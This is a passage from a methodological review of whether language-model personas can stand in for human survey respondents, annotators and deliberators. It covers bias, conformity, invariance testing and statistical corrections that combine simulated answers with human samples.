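If the model had learned how groups differ, demographics should still have helped with new raters. Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the earlier gain came from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, so their profiles identified them individually. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles.

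Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach a more favourable conclusion with richer profiles that include political ideology and sexuality. On hate speech, their best model scored 0.73 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.42 for a model given only the text. However, the text-only model was at a disadvantage because they trained it on majority verdicts and tested it on individual ones. Nearly all the raters in the test data were also in the training data, so the detailed profiles may again have identified individuals. A test on new raters would show whether this explains the result.

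Stated values are another alternative. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues used a language model to summarise a rater's values in a short text, based on examples of their ratings. These summaries retained at least 70% of the useful information in the examples and contained more of it than demographics did. Both methods need a person's own ratings, so they can extend a real rater's work to more texts but can't simulate someone who hasn't rated any.

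Simulated annotators may disagree too little even when they are given detailed personas. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 2, which is now obsolete, to simulate the six annotators of a set of tweets about Brexit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.35 among the real annotators and between 0.58 and 0.81 among the simulated ones. This resembles the flattening seen in simulated surveys.

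### Ratings used to train and evaluate other systems

The choice of raters affects the systems trained on their ratings. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that filters trained on ratings from African American or LGBTQ raters could outperform filters trained on larger sets of ratings from randomly assigned raters. Suvarna and colleagues tested how often existing moderation tools agreed with the groups the posts were about. The tools agreed 63.6% of the time on average, which is little better than labeling every post harmless, since about 40% of the posts were toxic. A small Llama model trained on the groups' own ratings beat the best existing tool by 5.5%.

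Neither study used simulated raters, so neither shows how much damage simulated ratings would do. The damage should depend on the kind of error. If the ratings are too strict everywhere, as in Simulation A, a developer can compensate by raising the score at which the filter removes a post. If they misjudge particular texts, as in Simulation B, the filter learns to misjudge similar texts. Evaluating the filter with the same simulated raters would not reveal the problem, because they would misjudge those texts too. Amin and colleagues warn that a model's consistency can entrench a wrong estimate in this way, and recommend regular checks by human raters, even where models estimate averages well.

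## Simulated deliberators and how they change their minds

People who deliberate are supposed to reconsider their opinions, so a simulated deliberation has to preserve more than a simulated survey does. According to Jang and colleagues, its personas must start with the population's opinions, including the differences between groups, and must change their minds because of what others say. If the starting opinions are wrong, the personas represent the wrong public. The transcript may also read well but have little to do with the final vote if the discussion doesn't really affect the personas' opinions.

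### Starting opinions

Before any debate, Jang and colleagues had 640 Korean personas choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. They compared the choices with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. With GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the survey share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups, and every group's average error was at least 21 points.

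The personas were no better at showing which of two groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. Many of the real differences were small, so sampling error in the surveys may explain some of the mismatches. But in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than five points, the personas matched the direction 14 times and reversed it 19 times.

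The other five models did about as badly. The six models' average error per question ranged from 23 to 31 points, and none matched more than 51 of the 110 directions. Giving the models personas more detailed than a few demographic facts didn't help. GPT-6-sol's error was 41 points without a persona, 30 with four demographic facts and 31 with a full life story.

The personas also agreed with each other too much, so a group of them has less to discuss than a real group would. On some of the original survey questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same top two options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

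### Changing sides without a conversation

Many personas changed position during the six-person debates, which began evenly split. To test whether the discussion caused this, Jang and colleagues reran the debates as sealed monologues, in which each persona spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol personas supported the first position at the end, averaged over 20 groups per question. The last column gives the national survey result on the same scale.

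| Question | After debate | After sealed monologues | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 | 4.1 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.2 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 | 4.2 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 | 3.1 |
| Childcare services or better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 | 3.5 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
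| Easier home loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | 3.2 |

The groups' final positions were nearly the same whether or not the personas could hear each other. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half a persona per group.

The conversation may still have had an effect. On most questions, nearly everyone ended up on one side even in the monologues, which left little for a discussion to change. The question about penalties is a better test because the personas were divided on it in the survey. On that question, a group's final count differed between debate and monologue by 1.2 personas more than between two runs of the same monologue, compared with an average of 0.32 more across all questions.

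Jang and colleagues also asked the personas the same question again without letting them speak. GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, but the groups stayed nearly evenly split. The shift to one side therefore seems to come from writing out arguments, with or without an audience.

Adding one line to the first-round prompt, stating which position the persona supported, stopped most of this movement. The share of GPT-6-sol personas changing sides fell from 48% to 0%, and in the other models it fell from 40–49% to 1–15%. Hiding a persona's own turns from the model during the private poll brought some of the movement back, so the model appears to follow what it has already written. It may be keeping its answers consistent, or it may be treating the added line as an instruction. Either way, one sentence in the prompt can determine whether the simulated public seems easy or very hard to persuade.

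Reading the transcripts would not reveal the problem. Two other language models rated the debates on how well speakers justified their views, respected each other and responded to earlier points. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high on all three as debates in which 47% of speakers did.

### Drift and excessive agreement

An early explanation for such movement was that personas drift towards the model's own opinion. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) simulated Republicans and Democrats discussing gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant, prompted only with "You are an American", represented the model's default view. With GPT-3.5, the partisans moved towards this default even when the third participant was absent. Two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate,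 whereas like-minded real people often become more extreme when they talk.

To test the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues also trained a small open model on answers written from one party's point of view and repeated the debates with the same personas. The personas then drifted towards the model's new bias. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that Republican personas moved towards Democratic positions while Democratic personas stayed near their starting point.

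The default view, which a model gives without a persona, explains less about GPT-6-sol. Nearly all its personas supported climate adaptation after the debates, although the model almost never chose that position without a persona. Without a persona, it also always preferred renewable energy to recycling technology, but on average only 1.5 of six personas did after the debates. On both questions, the personas mostly ended on the side that most of them had chosen in the initial survey. The model seems to drift towards the answer it usually gives for Korean personas, so its default view would not predict the result.

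Simulated groups can also agree too quickly. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified, then simulated some of the groups with digital twins. Each twin's prompt included the real person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. During the discussions, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 steps on a six-step scale among real people, and by 0.34 among twins based on Llama 3.1 8B. One participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but their twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

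Training the model on real discussions reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the fall among people. This also worked for topics and groups not in the training data, and for two other small models. However, the trained models still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions would change.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used a simpler design and found excessive conformity. They simulated 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. They measured the correlation between how far a person's rating was from the others' average and how much the person changed it. The correlation was about 0.32 among real people and higher in 11 of 12 models, significantly higher in eight.

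This measure can overstate conformity because the first rating is part of both quantities. If the others' average were always the same, someone who ignored it and gave two random ratings would still show a correlation of about 0.7. The models could see their first rating, which should limit the problem, but a control without other people's ratings would show how much of the correlation comes from their influence.

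### A real deliberation about nuclear reactors

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens deliberated on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after it studied the arguments, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from real people's answers to the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The personas read a short summary of each side's case, then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage of those who took a side that chose to resume construction.

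| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

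Only Claude Haiku's starting result was within sampling error of the panel's. Information slightly raised the share in favour of resuming construction among real people but lowered it in five of the six models. After the debates, a majority of each model's personas favoured halting construction, the opposite of the real result. Two models came close to the panel after the information stage, but only because their personas had started too favourable to the reactors and then moved in the wrong direction.

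The real panel changed more than these percentages show, because its share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The personas in the table had to choose a side from the beginning. When Jang and colleagues allowed them to be undecided, the undecided share also fell in every model, for example from 37% to 9% in GPT-4.1-mini. But 13 to 29% of the final answers would still have had to change to match the panel.

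The simulations captured differences between groups better than they had in the policy survey. In 21 comparisons where real groups initially differed by more than five points, the models identified the more supportive group 17 to 21 times. The personas included party affiliation this time, which probably helped. The simulated levels of support within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

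Telling the personas their real counterpart's initial position brought the final results closer to the panel's, mainly because they adopted the position they were told. Between 30 and 49% of the personas who were told a position had chosen a different one after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100% of these ended up on the side they were told. As with other circular personas, the researcher had supplied much of the answer. Memory of the real outcome doesn't explain the results. All six models knew that the panel had recommended resuming construction, and giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the panel's result.

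Jang and colleagues also gave each persona an argument against its position and varied the stated source. GPT-6-sol switched sides 75% of the time when the argument had no stated source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. It switched 93% of the time when the prompt presented the argument as the persona's own last turn. The other models also switched less often when the argument was attributed to a participant than when it had no stated source. This result and the excessive conformity that Proma and colleagues found can both be true, because Jang and colleagues compared source labels and did not test whether models follow others more than people do.

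The test's three rounds of short statements are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. But the lack of experts can't explain why the personas' opinions were wrong at the start, or why some groups moved so much when the real panel's overall split hardly changed.

### Information about pasta

In 2019, 526 American voters took part in a deliberation called *America in One Room*. *Before You Poll with LLMs* had language models play matching personas, gave them the same briefings, and asked five questions about people on the other side of politics, such as whether they think clearly. The real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much. DeepSeek V3 barely changed, and GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points. These models are now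 old, and they received only the briefings, while the people also took part in discussions.

When articles about gardening, chess and the history of pasta replaced the briefings, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the human change. The paper concludes that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. The result also shows that a before-and-after difference can't be taken as the effect of the briefings' information, since hostility fell without any political information. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefings made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61.

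The wording of the questions also mattered. The original questions referred to "those people" without saying who they were. When the questions named the opposing party, Gemini's change shrank from −1.36 to −0.34, close to the human result. Gemini may therefore have read "those people" differently after the briefing, although the two figures are not fully comparable because the second excludes independents.

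### Changed values and changed answers

Someone who gives a different answer after a discussion may now hold a different value, use the answer scale differently, or understand the question differently. Health researchers call the last two response shifts. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes patients who had never thought of physical symptoms as part of depression before treatment. If they learn to, their answers can change even if their condition doesn't.

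Invariance tests can help separate these causes by comparing answers from before and after the discussion instead of answers from two groups. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* treats a change in an item's intercept as a sign that people use the scale differently, and a change in loadings as a sign that the items mean something different to them or have become more or less important to the concept. If loadings and intercepts stay the same, a change in the average trait counts as real.

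Suppose a questionnaire has four items about strict environmental rules, each with a loading of 0.8, and the average score rises by 0.2 steps after a discussion. One item is about heavy fines for polluters. Any of these three changes could be responsible:

| What happened in the discussion | Change on the fines item | Change on each other item | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants came to value strict rules more | +0.2 | +0.2 | Equal loadings and intercepts, and a trait average 0.25 standard deviations higher |
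| Others proposed prison sentences, so fines now seem mild and easy to agree with | +0.8 | 0 | A higher intercept for the fines item |
| Participants now take the fines item to be about punishing foreign companies | +0.8 | 0 | A lower loading for the fines item, and a higher intercept |

If participants start choosing higher steps on all four items, the test will still register a change in values, even if their values haven't changed. A control group that reads something irrelevant can show how much of this shift occurs without the discussion.

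A simulation should also reproduce real response shifts. If a discussion changes how people understand the item on fines, it should change the simulated answers in the same way. Researchers therefore need answers from both people and simulations, before and after:

error in the change = (simulated after − simulated before) − (real after − real before)

They can calculate this for the trait average and for each item's loading and intercept.

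No published study seems to have run this test on simulated deliberators. Jang and colleagues could not have run it because they measured each opinion with a single choice between two positions. The closest example, *Talk2AI* (2026), followed 770 real people who talked with chatbots over four waves and tested two questionnaires, one on trust in language models and one on enjoyment of thinking. Requiring equal loadings and intercepts lowered CFI by .010 and .011, around the usual limit.

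Researchers often skip the test with people too. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed studies that follow people over time and found 597 variables that needed the test. The studies reported it for only 214 of them and showed equal intercepts for only 98.

### Simulated focus groups

Political parties use focus groups to hear how voters talk about an issue and to try out messages. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, argue that simulations can help only with trying out messages. To see how people form opinions together, a party needs real people, however low the stakes and however good the data behind the personas. For testing messages, whether a simulation is suitable depends on how serious a mistake would be and how closely the personas are based on real voters. Generic personas may be good enough for an internal brainstorm, but a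 party should test an important message on real people before using it. In his interview with Karpas, Novelli says that a decision such as whether to enter an alliance should never rest on a simulated group.

These rules come from a review of earlier research, not from an experiment, and the first has stronger evidence. Personas reach similar results whether they reflect in isolation or debate each other, which is a good reason not to use them to study group dynamics. Using personas to compare messages is a more limited task, but it still assumes that they respond to what a message says. A party could check this by including an irrelevant message, like the articles about pasta.

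Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction reruns a simulation until it gets the result it wants. The effect of restating a position shows that this would be easy.

They put AI that moderates or summarises a discussion among real people in a separate category. Such a tool may influence the participants, but the opinions are still their own, so it doesn't have to reproduce a population's values.

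### Finding arguments on several sides

Simulated debates are more useful for collecting arguments. In Jang and colleagues' debates, GPT-6-sol personas gave on average 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and 76% gave reasons for both sides. A civil servant preparing a real consultation could use a list of these reasons to check whether the briefing material leaves out an objection. It matters little for this purpose that the model assigns an argument to the wrong age group, as long as nobody uses the transcript to judge who holds a view or how common it is.

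The personas can give reasons for both sides without changing their minds. When the prompts fixed their positions, 86% did so, compared with 61% in similar debates without fixed positions. Restating the positions is therefore useful for someone who only wants arguments, but it would spoil a study of opinion change.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, argue that letting models answer in their own words can also reveal minority views and concerns that a researcher didn't anticipate. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Jang and colleagues likewise had no record of real people's arguments for comparison, and they used language models to do the counting. A direct test would be to list the arguments from a real deliberation and check how many the simulation produces. It should include a separate count of arguments that only a few participants made, since a simulation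 that favours typical opinions is most likely to miss those.

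## What to do when a simulation fails a test

A failed test rules out some uses of a simulation and leaves others open. The table matches common failures with responses.

| Failure | Response | What remains ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| One or two items show DIF | Drop these items or give them less weight | Claims about the part of the value that only those items cover |
| Loadings match but intercepts don't | Study how the value varies with age, income and so on | Comparing average levels of the value |
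| Effects have the right direction but the wrong size | Report only the direction | Effect sizes and sample-size planning |
| Answers are wrong for one group | Interview members of that group | Simulated results for that group |
| The persona determines the answers too strongly, or too weakly | Change the information in the prompt | Any use until the new version passes |
| Averages or shares are wrong | Correct them with a human sample | Using the individual simulated answers |
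| Answers never vary, or the order of groups is reversed | Do not use the simulation | Everything that depends on those answers |

After any repair, researchers should repeat the failed test on human data that they did not use to choose it.

### Dropping items and narrowing the claim

In the earlier example, one of four tradition items was 0.3 steps too high, which raised the scale average by 0.075. Halving the item's weight reduces this error to about 0.04, and dropping the item removes it. The researcher has to make the same change in the human data, or the two scales will differ. A shorter scale is also less reliable. If the items have an average correlation of 0.3, alpha falls from 0.63 with four items to 0.56 with three. And if the dropped item was the only one about religion, the scale no longer covers that part of tradition.

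Narrowing the claim takes no extra work, but it is easy to abuse. A researcher who excludes one group after another until the simulation passes has learned little about the groups that remain. Narrowing the claim to the direction of an effect is safe only if the simulation also shows no effect where people show none.

### Giving the model more information about people

If a simulation gives inaccurate answers, one option is to describe each person in more detail. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this with digital twins from earlier studies. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the people's answers and the twins', leaving how far each answer was above or below that average. With no personal information, the twins' differences from the average explained 0.10% of the variation in the people's differences. Demographics raised this to 2.19%,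 and full records from earlier surveys raised it to 4.44%.

People's inconsistency can't explain such low figures. When a related group of participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation was stable. A regression using the same records explained 9%, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the test questions. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins.

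Richer data helps most when it is about the question being asked. In one dataset, the twins captured 13.4 percentage points of the question-specific variation on ten policy questions, but only 0.4 points on 29 other questions. This may be why Park's two-hour interviews about people's lives and social views worked much better for a survey of social attitudes.

Abels and colleagues described personas by their values instead of their demographics. They took real people's answers to the ten World Values Survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence about the persona. They told this model to limit what each sentence implied, so that opposition to homosexuality, for example, wouldn't suggest conservative views on everything. Sentences written without this instruction led to larger errors. The table shows the average error in country averages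 on other survey questions across twelve models, as a share of the answer scale.

| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| Country name | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| Demographic personas | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.175 |
| Value personas | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.121 |

Value personas reduced the errors and more than halved the difference between the two countries, from 0.075 with demographic personas to 0.035. But the method requires real people's answers to the value items in every country. Some of the test questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable, are also close in meaning to the value items, so part of the improvement may come from personas that imply the answer.

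The simulated answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probability p of each answer:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(β × answer)

A T above 1 makes unlikely answers more likely, and β keeps the average unchanged. Choosing T using the other questions and applying it to the one being tested brought the spread of simulated answers close to that of human answers. Because the adjustment treats each question separately, it can't create links between a person's answers that the simulation lacks.

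Real survey results can also go into the prompt. Bang and colleagues asked models to estimate the answers of groups such as women or young voters. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 27 group members, and when the prompt included the real result for the whole population, as accurate as a poll of 163. Much of this gain comes from simple arithmetic:

group estimate = real overall result + (simulated group result − simulated overall result)

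This alone raised the figure from 27 to 116, because a model's errors for a group and for the whole population tend to be similar. It doesn't fix errors in the simulated gap between the group and the population. In the earlier example, the simulation put support for a policy at 56% overall and 46% among Republicans, when the real figures were 50% and 30%. The formula gives 50 + (46 − 56) = 40% for Republicans, which is closer but still 10 points too high. The method also produces percentages for whole groups, not individual respondents, so it can't repair a scale.

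### Training on a small pilot

A researcher who has surveyed a few people can train the model on their answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the answers of 74 people and simulated the rest. They also calculated each person's discernment, which is how much more accurate that person rated the true claims than the false ones.

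They then made three comparisons. The first was how closely the correlations between discernment and 12 characteristics, such as age and trust in intuition, matched those among real people (1 is a perfect match). The second was the distance between the simulated and real distributions of discernment (lower is better). The third was the correlation between each person's real and simulated scores.

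| Method | Match of relationships | Distance between distributions | Match with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Untrained, one claim per prompt | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Trained, answers written as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Trained, answers chosen by an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The better of the two trained versions clearly improved the distribution. On the other two measures, it did better than an untrained model asked about one claim at a time, but the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, and the two differed greatly even though they were trained on the same answers.

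The best version did worse for conservatives, with a match of relationships of 0.40, compared with 0.73 for liberals and 0.86 for independents. The 95% interval for conservatives is wide (0.00 to 0.65), but it lies below the interval for the whole sample (0.76 to 0.89). One reason may be that a pilot of 74 people probably included only about 11 conservatives. Part of the drop may also be due to sample size, because correlations measured in only 215 real conservatives are less precise, which lowers the match even for a perfect simulation. Comparing the result with random groups of 215 people would show how much of the drop sample size explains.

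Training helped much less when the test used new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on people's answers to one survey and tested on later studies. Training raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the average error in the mean answer to each question grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The model also captured less of how individuals differed on particular questions. In another dataset, one trained model explained 7.6% of individual differences in the studies used for training, while an untrained model explained 1.5%. In new studies, the trained model explained 0.7% and the untrained model 1.8%. A pilot is therefore more likely to help simulate more people answering the same questions than to help simulate answers to new ones.

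### Correcting an estimate with human answers

A researcher can measure the average error of the simulated answers and subtract it, instead of improving the answers themselves. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method that combines a few real measurements with many predictions.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. The researcher also interviews 400 real people and simulates each of them. Of these 400, 55% support the policy, compared with 60% of their twins. The twins overstate support by five points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57%:

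corrected estimate = simulated share in the large sample + (human share − twin share among those interviewed)

The result differs from the 55% in the interviews because the 400 twins are slightly less supportive than the 10,000 simulated people. This suggests that the people interviewed are also slightly less supportive than the population, and the correction adjusts for that.

The method works even if the simulation is badly biased, but the profiles of the 400 and the 10,000 must come from the same population, or the researcher must weight them to match. The model also can't have been trained on the interviewed people's answers. Choi and colleagues show that a model that has memorised those answers makes no errors on them, so the researcher finds no error to subtract, however wrong the model is about everyone else.

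A mixed-subjects design uses PPI from the planning stage. The researcher estimates how informative the simulated answers will be, then chooses the cheapest combination of real and simulated people that gives the required precision.

Bang and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that needs no twins. They count the simulation as a fixed number of extra respondents, which they set using its accuracy in past surveys. If it counts as 23 people, the estimate is (400 × 55 + 23 × 62) / 423 = 55.4%. This reduces the average error across many questions, but it does not remove the bias from any one of them.

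### When the correction saves interviews

The correction saves interviews only if the difference between people and their twins varies less than people's own answers do. With n interviews and N simulated people,

variance of corrected estimate = variance of (human − twin) / n + variance of simulated answers / N

The variance of an estimate from the interviews alone is the variance of human answers divided by n. In the example, the variance of human answers is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If 15% of people give a different answer from their twin, the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the 400 interviews combined with the simulation give an estimate as precise as about 630 interviews alone would. If 35% do, the variance is 0.3475 and the combined estimate is only as precise as about 280 interviews alone, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the simulation.

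An improved version, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the simulation a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = human share + λ × (simulated share in the large sample − twin share)

The weight ranges from 0, which leaves the human result unchanged, to 1, which applies the full correction. The best weight is the covariance of human and twin answers divided by the variance of twin answers, limited to this range. The next table shows how many ordinary interviews the 400 would be worth.

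| People whose twin answers differently | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 630 | 750 |
| 24% | 400 | 535 |
| 35% | 280 | 435 |
| 49% (no better than chance) | 200 | 400 |

With the full correction, the simulation saves interviews only if fewer than about 24% of people differ from their twin. This standard is demanding, since the best interview-based agents differed from their participants on over a quarter of answers, though many of those questions had more than two options.

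A simulation's accuracy does not by itself determine how many interviews it can save. If simulated twins always answer one step too high, every answer is wrong, but subtracting one step corrects them all. Twins who all give the population's average answer estimate that average accurately, but they save no interviews because their answers contain no information about how people differ.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best weight to give the simulation was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. With the same number of interviews for every question, the weighted correction reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second. Using past surveys to predict which questions the simulation would be least informative about, and asking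 more people those questions, raised the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer interviews.

If the simulated answers explain a share R² of the variation among people, and the researcher uses the best weight,

equivalent interviews = n / (1 − R² + R² × n / N)

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives an example in which R² is 0.60. At that level, 10,000 additional records make 1,000 respondents as informative as about 2,174. But the twins that Ahn and colleagues studied explained only 2 to 11% of individual differences, so even unlimited simulated people would make 1,000 interviews only as informative as roughly 1,020 to 1,120.

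Studies have found gains of about this size. Hullman and colleagues describe a mixed-subjects study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human decisions as informative as 11,275 at most. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimated average calorie intake and average answers to two opinion questions. Without correction, its four kinds of simulation were off by 35 to 86% on average. A weighted correction using 100 people reduced this to 3 to 5%, but made the sample only as informative as one at most 14% larger. The average weight on the simulation was between 0.05 and 0.3, so most of the accuracy came from the 100 people.

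Correcting a good simulation with a small human sample can also make it worse, because the correction replaces the simulation's error with sampling error, which may be larger. In Choi and colleagues' survey, the real average rating of the false claims was 2.04 on a four-step scale. An untrained model asked about one claim at a time gave 2.01, but correcting it with the 74-person pilot gave 2.12. There is no general rule for how many people are enough. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists factors that affect the number, including the variability of the answers and the subgroup of interest.

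### What a corrected average leaves wrong

Suppose a simulation overstates support for a policy by 10 points in one group and understates it by 10 points in another group of equal size. The average error is zero, so the pooled correction changes nothing. The estimate for the whole population is right, but each group's estimate is still wrong, and the estimated difference between the groups is off by 20 points.

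A pooled correction can even increase a group's error. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one to their calorie estimates, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The error also fell in the five other groups they list. Researchers can instead correct each group separately, or correct the difference between groups directly, since PPI also works for regression coefficients. Either way, they need enough people from each group. With 200 people per group, the standard error is about 3.5 points for each group's human result and about 5 points for the difference between groups.

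Correcting an average also doesn't make a scale measure the same value. If the simulation's loadings are too high, a correction can make the average score right, but the simulated answers will still exaggerate the difference between traditional and untraditional people. The correction changes only the reported average, so anyone who reuses the simulated answers for another analysis also reuses their errors. Most of the coverage gap that Kumagae and Kaneko found remained even when the answers to each question were adjusted to match the human distribution.

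The correction also brings in any flaws of the human questionnaire, so researchers still have to test it for invariance among people.

### Informal checks and statistical guarantees

Many researchers check a simulation against some human results and then use it for similar questions without correction. Hullman and colleagues argue in their February 2026 paper that this can't support confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis and reports the answer as a finding. Simulated answers can replace human ones without correction only if the questions are not in the model's training data and the errors are unrelated to the variables in the analysis. A model's accuracy on questions it has seen is little evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Errors that cancel in the average can still distort the estimated effect of a variable such as ideology if they are related to it.

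High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Egami and colleagues in which model-generated labels were 90% accurate. Using those labels in a regression biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To verify the condition, a researcher needs human answers to the questions being studied, and those answers allow a statistical correction whether or not the condition holds.

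A researcher with a fixed list of 200 questions can choose 50 at random, ask people those 50, and use their answers to estimate the simulation's average error on the whole list. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the questions, provided the researcher doesn't use the same 50 to improve the prompt. But a low average error doesn't guarantee that any single answer is accurate. For the best model that Bang and colleagues tested, the tenth of the questions with the largest errors accounted for half of the squared error.

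Defenders of simulation reply that the standard can be lower for exploratory work. If researchers use simulated people only to choose which studies to run with real ones, a mistake wastes a study but doesn't produce a false finding. Hullman and colleagues agree that this is less risky, but they doubt that it always saves effort. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people showed none. Suppose 10 of 100 hypothesized effects are real. At those rates, simulation would select about 8 of the 10 real effects and 75 of the 90 others, so about one in ten of the selected effects would be real, about the same proportion as without simulation.

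Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect is more promising. Simulated and human effect sizes correlated at about 0.5 in one large collection of experiments and 0.85 in another. A later human study of the top-ranked ideas can catch false positives, but it will miss good ideas that ranked too low. Testing a few of the rejected ideas on people would show how often this happens.

The argument for exploration therefore holds when people make the final test and there is evidence that the simulation can separate good ideas from bad ones. It doesn't justify a company or party acting on the ranking without that test.

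### Requirements by purpose

Speaking for a group is different from estimating its answers. Even if a simulation matched every answer on a questionnaire, the group's members would have had no chance to object to the questions or raise an issue that the questionnaire left out. Abels and colleagues, whose method improved results most for countries that models represent poorly, also say that simulated answers should not replace public consultation.

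| Purpose | Tests the simulation should pass | Human data still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting items | Answers vary, use the whole scale and stay similar when the prompt wording changes | A pilot with real people before choosing the final items |
| Ranking options | The order matches human results for similar past options and holds across paraphrases; irrelevant options show no effect | A test of the leading options and a few rejected ones |
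| Estimating a population share | The difference between people and their twins varies less than people's own answers, or the best weight is clearly above zero | A representative sample answering the same question, for the correction |
| Comparing groups | Loadings and intercepts match across the real groups and between people and simulations; no item shows group-specific distortion | Enough members of each group to test and correct it separately |
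| Speaking for a group | No test is sufficient | The group's own members |
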